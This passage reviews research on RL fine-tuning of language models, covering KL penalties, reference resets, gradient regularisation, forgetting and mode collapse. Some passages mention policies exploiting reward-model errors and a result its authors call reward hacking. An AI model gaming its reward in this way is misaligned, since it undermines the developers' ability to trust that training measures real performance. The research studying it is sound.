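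Resetting the reference model therefore removes any fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model. With enough resets, the policy approaches the one that would be optimal without a penalty. If C is a bad answer, the true reward eventually falls, just as it would with a small β. But resetting is equivalent to using a smaller β only if every stage reaches its optimum, and two training runs with the same theoretical optimum can pass through different policies on the way.

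### Resets against a falling β

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether the route matters. They trained models to summarise forum posts, used a larger reward model for the "gold" scores, and replaced the reference model every 200 gradient steps. They tuned β for both methods. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the gold model scored a policy's summary above the reference summary.

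| Model | After SFT | GRPO, fixed reference model | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

For the smallest Pythia model, they also kept the original reference model and lowered β to β/2 in the second stage, β/3 in the third, and so on, so that each stage had the same theoretical optimum as the corresponding stage with resets. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets. In another comparison, resets at β = 0.3 and a fixed reference model at β = 0.06 reached similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. A weaker penalty therefore doesn't explain the whole benefit of resets.

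The two schedules may not have matched exactly. Ackermann and colleagues put the penalty in the loss and used the TRL library's standard estimator, which for GRPO is normally k3. The β/n rule applies to the reverse KL, whereas k3 in the loss follows the gradient of a forward KL. With a forward KL in the three-answer example, two stages at β = 2 give C a probability of 58%, while one stage at β = 1 gives it 62%. A difference of that size probably doesn't explain the results, but it makes the comparison less exact.

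They offer two explanations. One is that a reset holds the policy close to the good answers it has just found, whereas lowering β still leaves it pulled towards the original model. The other, which they develop further, concerns how sharply the reward changes when the policy changes slightly. After each reset, the gradient was large and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank. As it shrank, random changes to the policy's weights lowered the reward less, and the reward model agreed more often with the gold model about which of the policy's answers was better.

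A flatter region should be safer because a high score that disappears after a trivial change to the answer is likely to be an error, and a policy that depends on such scores sits on a sharp peak. Suppose two answers are nearly identical, and their true rewards differ by one point. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people should choose the better one 73% of the time. If the reward model scores them three points apart, it predicts 95% instead. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this argument for policies that choose from a continuous range of actions with bell-curve noise. Text isn't continuous, and the theorem doesn't rule out broad, flat regions where the reward model is wrong.

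### Penalising the size of the gradient

If flatness is what helps, training can aim for it directly. Gradient regularisation maximises

average reward − γ × (length of the policy gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the regularisation. The exact gradient of the second term would need second derivatives. The program instead calculates the policy gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, calculates the gradient again on the same answers, and uses the difference between the two. This takes an extra forward and backward pass through the model but no reference model.

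In the GSM8K experiments, gradient regularisation gave the highest accuracy with both kinds of reward, and its lead was largest with the judge. On MATH, with a rule-based reward and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached 57.6%, compared with 54.8% without regularisation. The difference was clearest on types of question that the starting model solved 20% to 40% of the time. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on these fell from 39.0% to 37.6% without regularisation and rose from 39.8% to 41.8% with it. Ackermann and colleagues call the decline a form of reward hacking. Since most of the reward was for correct answers, the model may simply have improved on easy questions while getting worse on hard ones.

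These results support the explanation for why resets work, because the experiments changed the gradient's size without changing the reference model. But the models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the penalty on the gradient may also help by making training more stable in general.

### What limits drift when β is zero

A policy trained without a KL penalty still moves gradually, for several reasons:

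- Training reinforces only answers that the policy samples, so a very different kind of answer usually has to emerge through intermediate ones.
- A reward for correctness has a ceiling. Once every answer to a prompt is correct, the prompt no longer moves the policy.
- Clipping limits each round if the program takes several gradient steps per batch. Hu and colleagues take only one for the policy, so clipping does nothing in their recipe even though they set ε to 0.2.
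- The learning rate limits each step. *DAPO* and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* both use 0.000001. With the Adam optimiser, that is roughly the most a single weight can change in one step.
- Developers stop training. Hu and colleagues trained their largest model for 1,200 steps, so a weight could move by about 0.0012 in total.

Small changes to billions of weights can still alter a model's behaviour greatly, and none of these limits is defined relative to the starting model. *DeepTool* credits clipping with preventing excessive deviation from the reference policy, but the KL term is meant to do that, and *DeepTool* switches it off.

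### Human-preference rewards

The case for dropping the penalty is weaker when the reward is learned from human comparisons, because there is no correct answer beyond which a response can't improve. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes RLHF as typically including a KL penalty, often against the SFT model, because the policy may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors.

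Ackermann and colleagues tested this on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano in place of human labellers. The table gives the win rates of Qwen2.5 models against reference answers, in per cent. They tuned each form of regularisation and stopped every run early, based on its win rate on training prompts.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
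| GRPO, no regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| GRPO, KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| GRPO, gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

For the two smaller models, training without regularisation achieved almost nothing. Resets did no better overall than a fixed reference model, so their large advantage in summarisation does not extend to every task. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with two more SFT models and reward models. Gradient regularisation did best in two of the three cases, and resets did best in the case with the most accurate reward model. GPT-4.1 Nano made both the comparisons used in training and the final judgements, so the win rates measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

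Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the gold reward no more than stopping an unpenalised run earlier did. On AlpacaFarm, the penalty added between 4 and 9 points even though the unpenalised runs also stopped early. The two studies used different models, tasks and judges, which may explain the difference.

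## How distance from the starting model affects forgetting and diversity

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, InstructGPT's benchmark scores fell after PPO. Training can also make a model's answers to a single prompt more alike, as Kirk and colleagues found for RLHF. In both cases the model moves away from the starting model. The KL penalty is meant to limit that movement, but it affects forgetting and diversity less than that purpose would suggest.

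### Forgetting at equal performance on the new task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They used the same prompts for SFT and RL. For RL they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty. For SFT they used solutions written by other models, DeepSeek's R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

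A method that learns less usually forgets less too, so comparing one RL run with one SFT run would show little. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and retaining old abilities. At equal performance on the new task, RL forgot less. Its scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed, while SFT's fell as it improved on the new task. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with large losses on the old benchmarks.

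They found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model learned to pick up a can, and they tested whether it could still open and close drawers. This experiment used REINFORCE instead of GRPO. When they repeated SFT on the chemistry questions with 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, these larger models started from higher scores but still lost old abilities as they approached high accuracy.

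### What predicts forgetting

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of complete training runs, which would have taken too much compute with language models. They instead used a small network that classifies handwritten digits as even or odd. The network outputs a digit, and any digit of the correct parity counts as right, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. Many different policies therefore solve the task perfectly. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by how much of that skill it lost.

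The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL, KL(starting model || trained model), measured on the new task. A quadratic curve in this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve. The reverse KL did almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, while measures of how much the weights had changed reached only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the R² for forward KL was lower, at 0.71, which the paper attributes to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. A developer could use forward KL to predict forgetting without any data from the old tasks.

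KL could predict forgetting without causing it, so they also varied the KL directly. For each picture, they calculated the mix of labels that would make the network fully correct while moving it as little as possible. For example, if the starting network labels an even digit as 2 in 30% of cases, as 4 in 20%, and as an odd digit in the rest, the ideal labels are 2 in 60% of cases and 4 in 40%. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL. In this task, then, RL had no advantage beyond the policy it produced.

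### On-policy data or negative examples

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and makes bad ones less likely. Either difference might reduce forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the two effects.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
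| Fixed data | SFT | SimPO |

REINFORCE, which used no negative examples, behaved like GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT despite using them. The on-policy methods, GRPO and REINFORCE, reached the same accuracy as the offline methods with a much smaller KL from the starting model. Negative examples therefore can't explain why the on-policy methods preserved old abilities.

### The nearest correct policy

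Shenfeld and colleagues support this result with a theorem. Suppose the starting policy gives two correct answers 40% and 20% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 40%. Discarding the wrong answer and rescaling gives the correct answers probabilities of about 67% and 33%. Among all policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy, log(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51 nats. A policy that always gave the second answer would also always be correct, but its reverse KL would be about 1.61 nats.

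The theorem treats policy-gradient training as repeatedly filtering the current policy's answers and fitting the network to those that remain. This process converges to the nearest always-correct policy that the network can represent, provided that rewards are 0 or 1, the number of possible answers is finite, the network can represent an always-correct policy, and the available policies form an exponential family. Neural networks generally lack the geometry of an exponential family, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge.

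The theorem also requires each fitting step to be complete, or its errors to add up to a finite total. GRPO instead takes one or a few gradient steps before it samples again. If the policy has a separate logit for each answer, the gradient raises each correct answer's logit in proportion to the answer's current probability, so the more common answer gains faster. In the example, exact gradient ascent in small steps gives the two correct answers 84% and 14% by the time accuracy reaches 98%, which moves the odds between them from 2:1 to 6:1. The policy is still fairly near its start, at 0.51 nats, compared with 0.42 for the nearest policy with the same accuracy. The theorem therefore describes only approximately where policy-gradient training tends to end up.

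Also, the theorem concerns the reverse KL, while the forward KL predicted forgetting best. This makes no difference for a policy that can take any form, because minimising either KL at a given accuracy keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. But a real network has to compromise between prompts, so minimising one KL can give a different policy from minimising the other.

### A weaker link with KL

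Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL forgets less than SFT. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks, then tested them on the other two and on mathematics and safety. For SFT, they generated answers with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and kept only the correct ones. The table gives results for the larger models in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

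| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
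| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Some of the losses after SFT may come from a change in the format of the model's answers rather than lost ability. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate in general conversation on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero, as it would if the model had started to treat every request as an arithmetic puzzle. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the trained models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the starting model. On a scale where 1 means no change, their RL models scored 0.94 and their SFT models 0.56, so a change of format probably doesn't explain all of the losses.

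The GRPO runs in the table used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE forgot about as little as those trained with GRPO in most cases, but they also learned less. On Countdown, for example, REINFORCE improved the Llama model by 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 points for GRPO. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the main protection against forgetting.

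They are less convinced that KL explains forgetting. Across their smaller models, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52 (R² = 0.27). Pooling the tasks lowers this correlation, because Countdown produced much larger divergences than the other tasks under every method. But KL also did not reliably predict forgetting within a single task. When the smallest Llama model was trained on general knowledge, SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers produced a KL of 48 nats and lowered scores on other tasks by 28.9 points. SFT on the model's own initial answers produced a smaller KL of 39 nats but lowered those scores by 34.6 points.

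This last result doesn't fit well with the theory behind *RL's Razor*. The starting model's own correct answers are samples from the nearest correct policy, just like the ideal labels in the digit task, so SFT on them should cause very little forgetting. But the measured KL shows that training didn't end near that policy. Chen and colleagues generated at most five answers per prompt and trained on them twice, so the network may have fitted those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from.

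When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached comparable accuracy with little or no forgetting. A model trained with SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run forgot only slightly more than one trained with GRPO. Developers may therefore be able to avoid most of the forgetting without generating new answers at every step.

### Why a reverse KL might preserve old abilities

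SFT minimises a forward KL to its target, which should spread probability widely, while RL minimises a reverse KL, which can ignore parts of the target. This suggests that RL might forget more than SFT. Chen and colleagues examined this with a simulation in which one bell curve stands for old knowledge and another for the new task.

SFT forgot less than RL when the policy was a single bell curve. By the time each method had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new task, overlap with the old knowledge had fallen by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under RL. The result reversed when the policy had two curves, one already covering the old knowledge. RL moved the second curve to the new task and left the first almost intact. SFT, whose samples came only from the new task, drew probability away from the first curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old knowledge. RL began to forget as well when the new task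 was further away.

A language model can behave in many more ways than a single bell curve can represent, so the second case is the better analogy. But the simulation has only five adjustable numbers, and it can't show whether a real network keeps its abilities separate enough for training to change one without changing the others.

### Updates that stop when there is nothing to learn

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images, on seven question-answering tasks, one after another. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen from each task's best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, which was not one of the seven tasks, the score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after SFT and rose to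 48.3% after GRPO.

SFT and GRPO did not learn equally well, which complicates the comparison. On questions about pathology images, SFT finished at 62.2% and GRPO at 41.3%. SFT also used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's and much smaller batches.

Removing GRPO's KL penalty lowered average accuracy on the seven tasks only slightly, from 60.0% to 59.5%. However, training became unstable on the last three tasks, and Lai and colleagues had to restart it several times. The resulting model also did worse on POPE, a separate test of whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture. When it reasoned before answering, it scored 74.2%, compared with 88.5% for the model trained with the penalty.

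Lai and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to GRPO's selective updates. GRPO gets no learning signal from a prompt when all its sampled answers earn the same reward, whereas SFT keeps training the model towards the supplied answer, whether the model has mastered the question or is far from solving it. This account overlaps with the on-policy explanation, because even REINFORCE without a baseline has an average gradient of zero on a prompt that the policy always gets right, since the updates from its own samples cancel out.

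One of their own results doesn't fit so well. When they removed prompts on which the model's sampled answers earned too little reward, keeping between 37% and 81% of each data set, the average loss from forgetting grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If such prompts hardly affect training, removing them should hardly affect forgetting. The researchers suggest that some of the removed prompts would have become solvable later, which could explain the lower accuracy but not obviously the greater forgetting.

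### On-policy distillation

RL and SFT differ in both the source of the answers and the kind of feedback. Distillation makes it easier to test the effect of the source alone, because a teacher model can give the same kind of feedback on any text. This feedback compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's at each token. The text can come from the teacher (off-policy) or the student (on-policy).

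Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, independently varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text, the direction of the KL divergence between them, and the learning rate. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter one on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, and ran similar experiments with Qwen models. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's.

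Forgetting depended on the learning rate. At 0.00001, the average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model had written the text. When the learning rate was varied in smaller steps on Countdown, off-policy training caused slightly less forgetting than on-policy training in nearly every comparison. With a forward KL to the teacher, using the low rate did not reduce accuracy on the new task. On-policy text helped students generalise to harder Countdown problems, but this advantage did not reliably last through later training with verifiable rewards.

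This contradicts the claim that training on one's own text is enough to prevent forgetting. It doesn't refute the explanation in *RL's Razor*, which concerns how far the trained model ends up from the starting model. RL with a correctness reward rewards any correct policy equally and tends to settle on a nearby one. Distillation pulls the student towards one teacher, even when the student generates the text, so both versions of distillation may end up equally far from the start. Learning rate alone is also unlikely to explain the earlier result, since Shenfeld and colleagues tried rates from 0.00001 upwards for both methods and compared their best trade-offs. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model then couldn't reach the same accuracy, even with more passes over the data. A teacher's probabilities for every token carry more information than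 a single written answer, which may be why distillation did not show this trade-off.

If forgetting depends on where training leads the model, a teacher close to the student should cause less of it. Self-distillation provides such a teacher. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SDFT, in which the teacher is the student model with a demonstration added to its prompt. The student writes answers without seeing the demonstration and learns from the teacher's probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that its on-policy method, SDPO, had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than GRPO on programming problems. SFT on the self-teacher's successful answers learned less and forgot more than SDPO. SDPO and SFT had similar teachers, so whether the student or the teacher wrote the text did seem to matter. However, SFT also differed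 by imitating the teacher's text instead of learning from its probabilities.

None of these comparisons of RL, SFT and distillation trained a model with more than about 8 billion parameters, so the effect at the scale of leading models remains unmeasured.

### Why the penalised optimum can be narrow

A policy can stay near the starting model and still give less varied answers, because dropping a common answer adds only a little reverse KL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a narrow policy is often the optimum of the usual objective, so perfect training would produce one.

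With a KL penalty of strength β, the odds between two answers at the optimum are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(difference in reward/β). When two answers earn the same reward, this factor is 1, so they keep their reference odds whatever the value of β. This is normally the case for correct answers under verifiable rewards, since each earns 1. If the reference model gives one correct solution 15% of the time and another 1% of the time, both become more common as wrong answers disappear, but the first remains 15 times as likely as the second.

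A small β magnifies differences in reward. A reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³, at β = 0.001, but by only 2.7 at β = 0.1. With a learned reward model, a difference of 0.1 may be only error, yet at the smaller β it determines which answer the trained model produces.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every answer keeps a probability above zero. Both statements are true, but a probability above zero can be so small that the model almost never gives that answer. In the example with three answers, B would have a probability of about six in a hundred million at the optimum for β = 0.1.

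For any two answers where the rarer one earns more, a single value of β makes them equally likely:

β = (r(b) − r(a)) / (log π_ref(a) − log π_ref(b))

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, two answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and their log-probabilities under the reference model differed by 1.9, so they became equally likely at β ≈ 0.13. A larger β favours the answer that is more common under the reference model, and a smaller β favours the one with the higher reward. With many good answers, usually no single β makes them all equally likely.

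Changing the direction of the penalty does not solve this, because equally rewarded answers also keep their reference odds under a forward KL penalty.

### Narrowing that the optimum does not explain

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across several values of β and random seeds, in all but one of the ordinary runs the model ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred.

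Their theory predicts less narrowing than this. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps the starting model's odds between them and would still sometimes write 2, unless the starting model almost never did. The training process must have added to the collapse. Gradient steps favour the more common of two correct answers, as in the example where the odds went from 2:1 to 6:1. Chance has a similar effect, because a batch with few 2s reinforces them less, and the next batch is likely to contain even fewer. Clipping can narrow the policy further if training reuses its samples.

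### Changing the target or the update

GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. It picks the good answer z that the reference model finds most probable and gives every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Suppose two correct answers have reference probabilities of 20% and 2%, and β is 0.1. The rarer answer gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 10 ≈ 0.23, exactly enough to offset its lower probability. In many runs of the task with two numbers, models trained with MARA learned to write 1 and 2 about equally often.

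They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests with a learned reward model, and measured the test reward with a second reward model not used in training. RLOO in the table is a policy-gradient method that uses the average reward of the other samples as its baseline.

| Method | Test reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
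| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

RL's effect on diversity here depends on the measure. GRPO and RLOO made the wording more varied and the meaning less varied, and they hardly changed the number of distinct kinds of answer. MARA had the highest test rewards but did not restore the variety of meaning. Its best count of distinct answers, 4.62, is less than two standard errors above the starting model's.

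MARA also treats every text as a separate answer. A long solution has a lower probability than a short one simply because it contains more tokens, and an oddly worded solution has a lower probability than a plain one. MARA gives both a larger bonus, even if they use the same method as the anchor.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to maximising average reward itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts. As another remedy, it proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. This removes the advantage that ordinary gradient steps give to common successes, so training settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Equally good outcomes become equally common, but an outcome with half the reward of another is still half as common, so the method suits tasks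 where bad outcomes earn almost nothing.

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the reverse KL is to blame because it reinforces the first successful answer found in training. Their method, DMPO, builds a target distribution over a group of sampled answers and approximately minimises the forward KL from that target to the policy. GX-Chen and colleagues found a forward KL penalty ineffective, but theirs measured distance from the reference model. Piskorz and colleagues' distillation experiments give some support to DMPO's approach, since a forward KL to the teacher raised pass@k more than a reverse KL did. But a teacher supplies probabilities for every possible next token, while DMPO's target covers only the answers in the group, so it can't preserve a solution that the policy no longer samples.
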